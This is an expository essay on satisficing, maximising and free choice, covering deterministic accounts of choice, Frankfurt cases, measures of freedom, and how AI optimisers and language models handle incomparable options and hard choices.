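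Choosing any option that meets a fixed threshold is equivalent to maximising a contrived function that is 1 for every option at or above the threshold and 0 for the rest. This construction doesn't work when the threshold depends on the best option available. Brown considers a rule on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the last is wrong because it falls short of 96. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the option worth 80 becomes right. The option worth 100 is right both times, so a single ordering would have to place it above the option worth 80 in the first case and level with it in the second.

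Whether a satisficer has a free choice also depends on how it uses its threshold. It might consider its options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. If it always considers the cello first, it will practise every Saturday, so its choice set has only one member even though three options meet the threshold.

Scheffler's hybrid view, which lets people favour their own projects even when this makes the overall outcome somewhat worse, requires us to separate benefits to the agent from benefits to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a simple version with two rankings, one that counts only benefits to other people and one that counts everyone's benefits but gives the agent's own ten times the usual weight. As in Portmore's proposal, an act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both.

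Suppose all 10 units from helping go to the neighbour, while all 7 units from writing or practising go to the agent. Helping scores 10 on both rankings. The novel and the cello each score 0 on the first and 70 on the second. No option beats another on both rankings, so all three are permissible. A pastime worth less than 1 to the agent would be impermissible, because helping would beat it on both. Watching television, if worth 2 to the agent, would be permissible even though the novel is worth 7, because neither benefits anyone else and so they tie on the first ranking. This rule avoids the complaint that morality leaves people like Jill too little freedom, but it also lets them waste their time. The figure of ten also seems arbitrary, according to the encyclopedia entry.

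Nozick suggests a different limit. Suppose you could save the victim without lying to the pursuer, but only by suffering a great loss yourself. You may sometimes lie instead. But if lying would be wrong even when the only alternative was to impose that loss on a neutral third party, you must bear it yourself.

Aspiration-based agents aim for a target instead of a maximum. AI safety researchers have designed them because pushing a quantity to its limit can be harmful. For instance, a household might want a robot to keep about 26 apples in stock, but not to buy as many as it can. On Saturday, an agent with a target range of 6 to 8 may write or practise but may not help the neighbour, because that option is above the range. A satisficer could help the neighbour, since it may always take the best option.

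If the target is a single number, the agent can aim to reach it on average. Suppose the target is 8. No option is worth 8, but the agent can help the neighbour with probability 1/3 and otherwise choose the novel or the cello, because 10 × 1/3 + 7 × 2/3 = 8. It can divide the remaining 2/3 between the novel and the cello in any way, so infinitely many lotteries meet the target.

Over several steps, the agent adjusts its target for what it has already achieved. Suppose the same three options are available on Saturday and Sunday, and the agent must reach a total of exactly 17. It may take any option on Saturday. If it takes the 10, it may take either 7 on Sunday, but if it takes a 7, it must take the 10 on Sunday. The agent can follow four of the nine possible paths, compared with one for a maximiser and all nine for a satisficer with a threshold of 7 each day.

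### Whether it is irrational to take less than the best

Someone who knows that helping the neighbour is worth 10 but practises the cello anyway seems irrational, since they have more reason to help. If so, a satisficer gains free choices only by being willing to act irrationally. A satisficer that picked at random among the three options would get 8 on average, 2 less than a maximiser.

Defenders of satisficing often reply that looking for the best option takes effort. This explains why it can be rational to stop looking, but not why it can be rational to turn down a better option one already knows about. Suppose that the effort of finding out about the neighbour's move would lower the value of helping by 4, to only 6. Someone who settles for the cello without finding out is then maximising after all.

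Philippa Foot thought consequentialism is compelling because it seems wrong ever to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jamie Dreier's reply that parents may reasonably care more about their own children's safety than about other children's, even when the result is worse from an impartial point of view. Someone who works on a novel instead of helping a neighbour could give a similar reason. But this doesn't justify taking an option that is worse from one's own point of view. A writer who ranks the novel first is maximising by their own ranking and has no free choice.

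The two-ranking version of Scheffler's view avoids this problem because it never combines the rankings. If "better" means higher on both rankings, the permissible options are exactly the maximal ones. Helping the neighbour and writing the novel are then incomparable, so someone who writes the novel is not knowingly choosing the worse option. An agent that follows this rule is a weak maximiser in Sen's sense, with an incomplete ordering.

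A satisficer with a single complete ranking cannot give this answer. It needs reasons that favour an option without requiring anyone to take it. Nozick's right-making features can work this way in morality, since he does not assume that an act is obligatory whenever it has some right-making features and no wrong-making ones. If all reasons worked this way, the extra 3 units would favour helping the neighbour without making it a mistake to practise the cello. Anyone who thinks rational people do whatever they have most reason to do will reject this. But even if the satisficer is irrational, all three options are in its choice set, because the model does not require agents to be rational.

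The objection doesn't apply to an aspiration-based agent if its target reflects what is valuable. If a household wants 26 apples, 40 are not better, so a robot that stops at 26 isn't turning down a better option. But if an option worth 10 really is better than one worth 7, an agent with a target range of 6 to 8 is harder to defend than a satisficer, because it has to refuse the better option every time.

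## Alternatives an agent considers but will not take

A maximiser with options worth 10, 7 and 3 takes the one worth 10, so by the model's definition it has no free choice. One reply is that this definition is wrong, and that an alternative is any option the agent can represent, can evaluate and would take if it ranked highest. By this definition, the agent has three alternatives if it can evaluate all three options, and a maximiser that can evaluate all its successors has as many alternatives as successors.

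This reply leaves the proof intact, since the proof shows only that the agent will not take the other options, not that it cannot. Van Inwagen thinks people also cannot take an option they see as clearly worse. Several writers on artificial intelligence disagree, basing their view on how a deterministic agent makes decisions.

### Choosing in a deterministic world

The computer scientist McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. The agent first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to. It then does the one whose result it prefers. If Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when the agent does a in s, its choice between two actions is:

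Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers more wealth to less. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million. The theory of results covers both actions and leaves open which one John takes. Adding the rule for choosing makes the whole theory deterministic, and it follows that he takes the action that leaves him with $2 million. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options.

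The word "otherwise" in the rule also covers ties and incomparable options. In both cases the agent takes a₂, so it never has a free choice in the model's sense. McCarthy still thinks the agent has a simple kind of free will, because it compares the consequences of its actions.

For McCarthy, free will depends on how an agent decides, not just on what it does. One program for noughts and crosses can work out the results of its possible moves, while another looks up its move for each position in a table. The two could play identically, but only the first would have McCarthy's kind of free will. The model of states leaves out this difference.

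McCarthy proposes an experiment to test whether apes have this kind of free will. An ape moves a lever left or right to release a prize, which bounces off six baffles and reaches either that ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 combinations. Suppose an ape learned to win the prize with half of these combinations and then won it with the other half too, without having to experiment again. McCarthy would take this as good evidence that apes can predict what their actions will lead to.

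In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the word "could" by describing a simple planning program. The program builds a list of states it has found a way to reach, starting with its own basic actions and adding whatever would follow from them. Similarly, if you can throw a rock, and throwing it would break a window, you can break the window. Yudkowsky thinks that when people feel they could do something, they have found a series of actions that would let them do it if they wanted to.

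In this sense, someone standing on a cliff could jump off it, even though it may be physically impossible that they will, because their brain will never choose to. Like van Inwagen, Yudkowsky separates this sense of "could" from "might". A person might have a heart attack at any time, but they could not have one whenever they wanted.

He also argues that a deterministic agent can't save effort by going straight to the action it was always going to take, because it doesn't know which action that is until it has compared several. McCarthy's table for noughts and crosses is only an apparent counterexample, since somebody had to work out the best moves to write the table.

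Gary Drescher makes a similar case in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He imagines a computer program that simulates a world and determines everything in it. An agent in this world can move right and get some fruit, or move left and fall off a cliff. It goes right because it works out what would happen if it went left. Drescher argues that the agent is really choosing, even though the outcome was settled in advance, just as a computer really adds a list of numbers even though their sum was settled in advance.

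Drescher goes further and argues that people have a choice about some facts they can't cause. Suppose the world is deterministic, so its state a billion years ago determined whether he would raise his right hand now. By raising his hand, he makes sure that the world was in a state that would lead to his raising it. He can't change the past, but he thinks he has as much choice about this fact as about whether to raise his hand.

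This contradicts a premise of van Inwagen's argument for incompatibilism, that nobody has a choice about the distant past. An incompatibilist can reverse Drescher's reasoning and argue that if nobody has a choice about the state of the world a billion years ago, and Drescher has no more choice about his hand than about that state, then he has no choice about his hand either. The example shows that he has a choice about both or about neither, but it doesn't show which.

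Drescher's view also affects how an agent should rank its alternatives. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Drescher expects $1 million from taking only the opaque box and $1,000 from taking both, so he recommends taking only the opaque box. Someone who considers only what their choice would cause will take both, because the choice can't change the contents and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Two maximisers who want only money can therefore disagree about which option is best.

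### What these accounts leave out

The accounts of McCarthy, Yudkowsky and Drescher resemble an older analysis of free will, which Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace from David Hume to G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer. On that analysis, a person could have acted differently if they would have done so under some condition, such as wanting to. Keith Lehrer objected that the person may be unable to meet the condition.

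Suppose a hypnotist has made someone unable to prefer tea to coffee. This person would take tea if they ranked it first, so tea counts as an alternative, but they can't rank it first. Morriston's Bonnie Chance is in the same position, since her nature prevents her from choosing what reason and morality rule out.

We could require the agent's ranking to respond to the facts. An ordinary maximiser that prefers hot coffee to tea might prefer tea if the coffee were cold, whereas the hypnotised person would still prefer coffee. This requirement excludes the hypnotised person, but it doesn't show that the ordinary maximiser could have ranked tea first while the coffee was hot. A critic who thinks freedom requires that ability will say the analysis omits it.

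It is also unclear what it means to suppose that a deterministic agent does something other than what it actually does. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* introduces this problem with a robot that learns its own source code, A. The robot believes that it can do either X or Y, and it does X. If it later runs A on the same observations, the result is X again. To ask what would have happened if it had done Y, the robot apparently must suppose that A returns Y on those observations, which is impossible. Drescher admits that he has no full theory of such suppositions, although his account of choice depends on them.

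McCarthy deliberately leaves out praise and blame, which he thinks require a more complicated theory. An agent that compares its options before taking the best one may have free will in his sense without being responsible for what it does.

### Responsibility without alternatives

If responsibility doesn't require alternatives, it may not matter whether a maximiser has any. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

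In Frankfurt's main example, a man named Black wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing, but would rather not interfere. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide on something else. He might then use hypnosis or a drug, or manipulate Jones's brain directly. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

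Frankfurt proposes instead that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This principle does not excuse Jones, because Black played no part in his decision. It need not excuse a maximiser either. A maximiser takes the option worth 10 because it is best, and would still take it if someone secretly made the other two unavailable.

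Boyle thinks that free choice and moral responsibility require options that reason cannot rank, so he needs an answer to Frankfurt. He gives two in *Free Choice, Incommensurable Goods and the Self-Refutation of Determinism* (2005), which Baur quotes and criticises. One resembles van Inwagen's point about the drunk driver, that people can be responsible for what their earlier choices made unavoidable. Baur replies that Frankfurt could accept this, because Frankfurt's example doesn't depend on anything Jones did earlier.

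Boyle's other answer is that Jones must *believe* he has an alternative. If Jones knew only one option was available, he would have nothing to choose between, and there would be no obvious reason to hold him responsible. If he believes he has two options, he can choose freely between them, even if one of them is not actually available.

Baur thinks this begs the question. Frankfurt would agree that people can be responsible when they wrongly believe they have alternatives, but he denies that responsibility requires alternatives at all. Boyle assumes that responsible people must at least believe they have alternatives, which is part of what he has to prove. Baur adds that this assumption undermines Boyle's own argument that determinism refutes itself. Boyle holds that determinists rely on norms of rational belief that apply only to people who can choose freely. But if free choice requires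 believing in alternatives, determinists who sincerely believe they have none are not choosing freely, and the norms don't apply to them.

Baur rejects Frankfurt's example for a different reason, which he takes from Kane. If the world is indeterministic, nobody can know what Jones will choose until he chooses it. If Black waits until then, he is too late to interfere, so Jones had an alternative. If Black interferes earlier, Jones has no alternative, but he isn't responsible either. The example therefore works only if we assume determinism.

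Frankfurt tries to avoid this by supposing that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to make one decision and never when he was about to make the other. He says the twitch and the decision must have some causal connection, but earlier events need not have determined the twitch. Baur doesn't think this is enough. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes another objection, that Jones still has a small alternative because he could have produced a different sign. A defender of Frankfurt can answer that whether someone's face twitches seems too trivial to make them responsible for anything.

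Kane's objection doesn't apply if Jones is a maximiser with a single best option, because Black can predict Jones's decision from his ranking without waiting for a twitch. But an incompatibilist may deny that this Jones is responsible even when Black is absent, so the example won't persuade everyone.

Even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility, people may still need alternatives to be free. Van Inwagen recalls that philosophers in the 1960s commonly defined acting freely as doing something when one could have done otherwise. By that definition, Jones is responsible but does not act freely. Some compatibilists also object to Frankfurt's argument. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, calls it a bad strategy for defending compatibilism and thinks stories like Frankfurt's should not change our minds.

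### Measuring freedom of choice

If alternatives matter to freedom, we can ask how much freedom a set of options, or *menu*, provides. The table applies five measures of this freedom to two agents. The first has only an option worth 10, and the second can also choose options worth 7 and 3. For the third measure, we assume that someone has prevented the first agent from taking the other two options.

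| Measure | {10} | {10, 7, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best option | 10 | 10 |
| Number of options | 1 | 3 |
| Share of options that nobody prevents | 1/3 | 1 |
| Entropy of a maximiser's choice | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Value freedom | 0 bits | about 0.29 bits |

If a menu is judged by its best option, adding an option worth 7 to a menu whose best option is worth 10 makes it no more useful to a maximiser. The larger menu can be more useful if the values might change before the agent chooses. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the option worth 7 will turn out to be worth 12. The larger menu then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4, while the smaller one is still worth 10.

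Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, calls this kind of benefit *option value* and distinguishes it from *access value*, the value of being able to do something whether or not one ever does it. He imagines a citizen so loyal that she would never criticise the government. Being free to criticise it has no option value for her, but many people would still object if the government took that freedom away. Sher proves that, under certain conditions, a measure that accounts for both values must be a weighted average of them.

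Counting options gives the larger menu three times as much freedom, and McCarthy's comparison also favours it. He treats one situation as at least as free as another if everything a person could achieve by a single action in the second is also achievable in the first. This doesn't require measuring freedom with a number, but it can't compare {10, 7} with {10, 3}, because each contains an option the other lacks.

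*Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) discusses the philosopher Hillel Steiner's proposal to measure a person's freedom by dividing the number of actions that nobody prevents the person from doing by that number plus the number of actions that somebody does prevent. Counting actions is difficult because someone who puts an arm out of a car window to signal a turn may have done one thing or several. Ian Carter, who defends a version of Steiner's measure, counts this as one bodily movement and gives more weight to movements with more extensive effects.

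Steiner's ratio can also differ between people who have only one option. It is 1/3 if others have prevented two actions and 1/10 if they have prevented nine. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu instead rank all menus with one option equally, because someone with no choice has no freedom of choice. In later work, they propose that an extra option adds no freedom if no rational person could prefer it to any of the existing ones. If every rational person would rank 10 above 7 and 3, a menu of all three then offers no more freedom than 10 alone.

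Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about what the agent will do. If the agent takes its options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). It is 1 bit for two options with probabilities of 0.5 each, about 0.47 bits for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for 1 and 0. A maximiser takes the 10 with certainty from either menu, so its entropy is 0, consistent with its choice set having only one member.

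The "value freedom" in *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* is also an entropy, but it is calculated from the options' values rather than from how often the agent takes them. Each option gets a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. For options with values 10, 7 and 3, the probabilities are about 95.2, 4.7 and 0.1 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits.

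However, the result depends on the unit of value. Dividing all three values by ten, to 1, 0.7 and 0.3, raises value freedom to about 1.53 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. The paper notes that the formula is sensitive to scale but sets the problem aside. Without an agreed unit, we can't use value freedom to tell whether one agent is freer than another.

Value freedom also rises when two actions lead to the same result. If an agent can reach its only destination through either of two identical doors, it has 1 bit of value freedom. The paper therefore suggests also considering how different the outcomes are. It adds that people's sense of freedom depends partly on memory. For example, a diner with no particular preference picks meatballs from a menu and is then annoyed when the waiter recommends herring. By then the diner has little value freedom but remembers having had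 more.

The paper also explains why agents consider options they didn't take. To learn from a success or failure, they have to work out which of their actions caused it, so they imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently. An investor who can't do this might blame a fall in the market on his choice of tie. The paper suggests that people believe in free will because they constantly imagine having made other choices. This may explain the belief, but imagining another choice doesn't show that they could have made it.

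### A paradox about the value of choice

Most people think it is useful to have a choice, but some also think it is valuable for its own sake. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that it isn't. He claims that if freedom of choice had intrinsic value, it would have to meet five conditions:

- *Rational diversity*: if it is rational to prefer x to y and also rational to prefer y to x, the menu {x, y} offers better freedom of choice than {x}.
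- *Dominated options*: freedom of choice does not get better when we add options that every rational person must rank below a particular option already on the menu.
- *Harmless expansion*: adding options never makes freedom of choice worse.
- *No-choice situations*: no menu with a single option offers better freedom of choice than another.
- *Transitivity*: if one menu offers at least as good freedom of choice as a second, and the second as a third, then the first offers at least as good freedom of choice as the third.

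His counterexample involves three options: buying insurance, doing without it, and getting the same insurance free. It can be rational to prefer buying to going without, or the reverse, but any rational person prefers free insurance to both. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. Start with {free} and add the other two options. By the condition on dominated options, freedom of choice does not get better. By harmless expansion, it does not get worse. So {free} is exactly as good as {buy, skip, free}.
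2. By harmless expansion, {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}.
3. By rational diversity, {buy, skip} is better than {buy}.
4. By transitivity, {free} is better than {buy}. But each has only one option, so this contradicts the condition on no-choice situations.

Gustafsson would give up rational diversity, because it is the only condition that implies some menus offer better freedom of choice than others. Without that condition, we can say that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to. Someone who thinks freedom of choice has intrinsic value must reject one of the other conditions instead.

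Sen seems to reject the condition on no-choice situations. He thinks a person who would have chosen to read *Cymbeline* is less unfree if ordered to read it than if ordered to read a film star's memoirs. But neither order gives the reader any choice, and Gustafsson answers that Sen is talking about a broader kind of freedom, which includes living as one would choose to live.

The other conditions a defender might reject depend on what counts as an alternative. The table compares two ways of counting.

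| Menu | All options | Options that a rational person could rank first |
|---|---|---|
| {buy} | 1 | 1 |
| {buy, skip} | 2 | 2 |
| {buy, skip, free} | 3 | 1 |
| {free} | 1 | 1 |

Counting only the options that a rational person could rank first satisfies every condition except harmless expansion. This is close to the model's definition of a free choice. Someone who leaves buying insurance and skipping it unranked has a free choice between them, but loses that choice when insurance becomes available at no charge.

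Gustafsson thinks that giving up harmless expansion has the implausible result that people can be worse off because someone offers them something better than anything they had. Suppose the free insurance is only slightly better than whichever of the other options a person prefers. If having a real choice between buying and skipping is worth 5, and the free insurance improves the outcome by only 1, the offer leaves the person 4 worse off. The problem remains even if the choice is worth less, since we can always imagine a smaller improvement.

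Counting every option avoids this result but violates the condition on dominated options. It fits the view that a maximiser's alternatives include everything it considers. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends a similar view. He thinks it is valuable to determine facts about the world through one's choices, and that a person with ten options can reject nine as well as choose one.

Against Hurka, Gustafsson imagines an employer who allows an employee to reduce her own salary to any lower amount. This gives her many more options to turn down, but it is hard to believe that having them is valuable in itself. He also argues for the condition on dominated options in two steps. The first step adds two free insurance policies that differ from the original only in ways no rational person would care about, which shouldn't improve freedom of choice. The second step makes the added options worse, by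 charging for one policy and removing all the cover from the other, which shouldn't improve it either. The resulting menu is {buy, skip, free}.

Hurka could reject the first step, because a person can turn down even a nearly identical policy. He would then have to find some intrinsic value in a choice between nearly identical cans of soup. Sher's loyal citizen is a better example for a defender of intrinsic value. Although she would never criticise the government, other people could rationally prefer to criticise it, so the condition on dominated options doesn't imply that her freedom to criticise it is worthless. Gustafsson can still explain the value of that freedom by what it might lead to, since she could change her mind.

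## Artificial agents that optimise and the choices they leave open

Many artificial agents are maximisers, which means they score every option and take the one with the highest score. They have no free choice unless two options tie for the top score. But people write the scoring rule, and how they write it affects which options stay open to the machine and who or what chooses between them.

### Weights and Pareto fronts

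Suppose a delivery robot can take quiet streets (A) or a main road (B). Its designers score each route out of 10 for safety and speed, giving A (8, 3) and B (4, 8). The usual way to choose is *scalarisation*, which combines the scores into one number. If safety has weight w and speed has weight (1 − w), A scores 8w + 3(1 − w) and B scores 4w + 8(1 − w).

| Safety weight | A | B | The robot takes |
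|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | B |
| 0.55 | 5.75 | 5.8 | B |
| 5/9 | 5.78 | 5.78 | either |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 | A |

The robot has a free choice only if the weight is exactly 5/9. Otherwise the designers made the decision when they set the weight, perhaps without thinking about these two routes. They may see no real difference between 0.55 and 0.56, but the robot takes the main road with the first weight and the quiet streets with the second.

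*Pareto optimisation* needs no weights. It discards an option if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. The remaining options, which are the maximal options of an incomplete ordering, form the *Pareto front*. A route scoring (3, 3) would drop out because A is safer and just as fast, but A and B would both stay. The robot can take only one route, so it still needs a person's decision, a coin toss or a weight added later to choose between them.

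A front may include options that scalarisation never selects. A route scoring (5, 5) is on the front with A and B, but at every weight either A or B has a higher weighted score, as happened with the teaching job under Levi's rule.

### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang (2025) argues in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?* that neither method lets a machine identify a hard choice, in which an agent prefers neither option but isn't indifferent between them. Wang calls this limitation the *Identification Problem* in a later version, *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at the FAccT 2026 conference.

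Scalarisation gives each option a single score, so either one option is better or the two tie. If A and B are incomparable, the robot cannot represent this. Even at a weight of 5/9, where they tie, making A slightly safer would lead the robot to always take A.

A Pareto front can contain unranked options, but it doesn't show why they are unranked. If people really do give safety a weight of 5/9, A and B are equally good, but the front is the same as it would be if they were incomparable. Making A slightly safer doesn't distinguish these cases, because the improved route and B are both still on the front.

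An easy choice can also leave both options on the front. A route scoring 7.9 for safety and 8 for speed does not remove A, because A is a tenth of a point safer. But almost anyone would give up that tenth for five more points of speed.

Wang thinks this causes three problems for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. The *blockage problem* affects strategies that give a machine several objectives. Designers may want to keep safety and speed separate because they doubt that one number can represent both, but the machine still has to act. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists three ways to select one option from a Pareto front. It argues that using an implicit weighting assumes a common measure that does not exist, breaking the tie arbitrarily gives up on aligning the machine with human values, and asking a person every time is impractical on a large scale.

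The objection to arbitrary selection is too strong. If two options are incomparable and better than all the others, a machine can pick between them at random and still follow the values that rule out the rest. But a Pareto front also includes options that people would clearly reject, so a random pick from the whole front could be a bad one.

*The Specification Trap* discusses Constitutional AI, a method of training language models with principles written in ordinary language. When two principles conflict, the system must decide which takes priority, and the principles may not settle this.

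The *untrustworthiness problem* arises because machines behave in ways people find alien. Someone who struggles to choose between the two routes will probably still struggle if A becomes slightly safer. A robot that switches from indifference to always taking A is responding to a difference that seems too small to matter.

The *unreliability problem* concerns methods that align machines by learning from people's preferences. Developers often ask people to choose between pairs of options, then fit scores to the options that predict these choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who have to choose between incomparable options may weigh their aims differently from one choice to the next, and so prefer x to y on one occasion and y to x on another.

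This can cause errors in the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of fitting the scores. In this model, the odds of choosing x over z are the odds of choosing x over y multiplied by the odds of choosing y over z. Suppose someone's safety weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7 each time they choose, and let A-plus be a safer version of A that scores (8.5, 3). This person chooses A-plus over B about 58 per cent of the time and B over A about 52 per cent of the time. From these figures, the model predicts that they will choose A-plus over A only 60 per cent of the time, but they will always choose A-plus because it is safer and just as fast. Asking them to choose between A-plus and A directly would reveal the mistake, but no set of finite scores could fit all three results.

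*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises the worry that someone whose own values conflict may be unable to give a morally authoritative answer. A comparison that forces them to choose will still produce an answer, and developers can't tell it apart from a real preference.

### Using several weightings at once

Wang proposes solving the Identification Problem with an ensemble, in which several models evaluate the same options. The proposal is conceptual, but in a small version, three models might give safety weights of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6.

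| Safety weight | A | A-plus | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.0 |
| 0.55 | 5.75 | 6.03 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.6 |

All three models rank A-plus above A, but their rankings of each against B differ. If the robot treats one option as better only when all three models rank it higher, the small-improvement test will show that A and B are incomparable. If two options tie, every model gives them equal scores. The ensemble can therefore distinguish ties from incomparable options, which neither scalarisation nor a Pareto front can do alone.

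The ranking depends on the rule for combining the models. If a majority is enough, B beats A by two to one, and A-plus beats B by two to one. With two objectives and an odd number of weights, a majority vote always gives the same ranking as the middle weight, here 0.55, so the ensemble would rank the options just as scalarisation with that single weight does.

Designers also have to choose the range of weights. As with the two jobs, a narrower range can settle the ranking. If the weights ran only from 0.5 to 0.55, every model would rank B first. So designers still have a lot of control over which choices count as hard, although they no longer have to settle every choice in advance.

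### Language models

Wang's concern extends to language models. They can generate text that describes a choice as hard, because people often write about hard choices, but they may not identify a hard choice when comparing options themselves.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested four models on questions that the information provided did not settle. For example, if someone ranks apples first, then pears, plums and grapes, that ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer apples and grapes to pears and plums. On almost every question of this kind, all four models preferred the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained one item and the other contained 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

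In another test, the models were given a list of comparisons and had to work out whether one item ranked above another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when none followed from the list. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B made the opposite mistake, calling items incomparable without searching far enough for a chain of comparisons that connected them. Offering "not enough information" as a possible answer helped Gemini, but led Claude to choose it even when the list settled the question.

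Newer models have replaced these four, and the questions were about missing information rather than incomparable values. Still, it should be easier to notice that a list does not rank two bundles than to notice that one's own values do not rank two options.

A language model may also contain something like an ensemble that nobody designed. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of items in sets of 50. In one set, based on dilemmas about a runaway car, the models had to choose which person to sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that random noise around a single ordering could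 not explain such patterns, even after they controlled for the wording and order of the questions.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that these cycles come from combining several consistent orderings. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to use any of the orderings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. It will choose x over y two-thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x. They fitted mixtures of orderings to each model's answers, and these often predicted its choices better than a single ordering did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

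On this account, chance partly determines the choice, because each user gets an answer from only one of the orderings. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several orderings, and do not claim to have found them inside the models.

The orderings need not represent different values, either. It also took several orderings to explain some models' answers about which US cities have larger populations. For OLMo 3 7B, the effective number was 4.86, even though there is only one correct ordering. Members of an ensemble could therefore disagree because they lack the facts, rather than because a choice is hard. Wang's proposal works best if the members have the same factual information and differ only in how they weigh it.

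### Asking people to decide

A machine that identifies a hard choice could ask a person to make it. Chang, who thinks people can settle hard choices by committing to an option, has proposed designing machines that recognise these choices so that people can be involved in making them. Bryce Goodman applies Chang's theory to algorithmic fairness and argues that people, not machines, should decide which idea of fairness an algorithm reflects.

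Wang criticises both Goodman and Chang, and takes an approach that engages more closely with the technology. One advantage is that it covers different kinds of optimiser. Goodman argues that parity is a problem for the utility model of choice, which represents an agent as having a single utility function. A Pareto optimiser has no such function, so showing that it misses hard choices requires a separate argument. Chang's proposal depends on solving the Identification Problem, since a machine can't refer hard choices to people unless it can identify them. Wang also argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings where machines make decisions. For instance, a robot that has to swerve immediately has no time to consult a person.

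Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that Chang's solution can work for robots. They accept her claim that options like Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. But they think parity would be hard for a robot to learn because it is not transitive, as Chang's example of the sorbet and two pies illustrates. They infer that the training data would have to describe pairs of items, which would make it enormously complex.

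The ensemble suggests this may be avoidable. It uses each route's own scores to calculate which routes are unranked relative to each other. This relation is not transitive, since A and A-plus are both unranked relative to B, but A-plus is better than A. However, the scores may be hard to obtain. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that value does not increase steadily with measurable features. A tenth car, for example, is worth much less to its owner than the first. A robot that measures only minutes and accident rates would still need people to say how much differences in them matter.

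Laitinen and Sahlgren's other objection is that robots lack *normative powers*, such as the power to create an obligation by making a promise. A robot may take one route rather than another, but its doing so does not create a new reason for taking that route. They also doubt that designers can exercise this power for the robot in advance, for three reasons:

- If the designers tell the robot always to prefer P to R, it no longer recognises the choice as hard.
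- The instruction doesn't tell the robot what to do if it has to choose between P and a slightly improved R.
- The designers may not have the authority to decide. Someone who rigs a voting machine has power over the result, but is not exercising the voters' right to choose.

The second reason applies to instructions about particular pairs. If designers fix the safety weight at 0.6, they settle every comparison between routes except exact ties. But the robot then treats every choice as easy, which is the first objection. Other people may also reasonably ask who gave the designers the right to decide how much risk they should face.

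Users have more authority over choices that affect only them, but Laitinen and Sahlgren think a user can make a particular hard choice only while the robot is facing it. The robot might stop and phone them, for example, but then it would not be fully autonomous. This overlooks delegation. A user could authorise the robot's choice without making it, by telling the robot to take either route when neither is better, just as someone might let a friend order for them in a restaurant.

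### Letting the machine change its objectives

Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that the simplest solution may be for the robot to treat both options as good enough and toss a coin. This gives the robot a free choice in the model's sense. For Wang, however, this is only picking. People can resolve a hard choice by thinking about what they want and changing their goals, but Wang knows of no technique that would let a machine do this on its own. This is the *Resolution Problem*, and it would remain even if machines could identify hard choices perfectly.

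The problem is more serious for some choices than for others. A delivery robot can choose between routes by coin toss, since it does not need a deeper commitment to quiet streets. A coin toss seems less satisfactory when a machine is helping to run someone's life, because its choices should be consistent over time. Someone who wants to become a musician would not want an assistant to book music lessons one week and sell their instrument the next.

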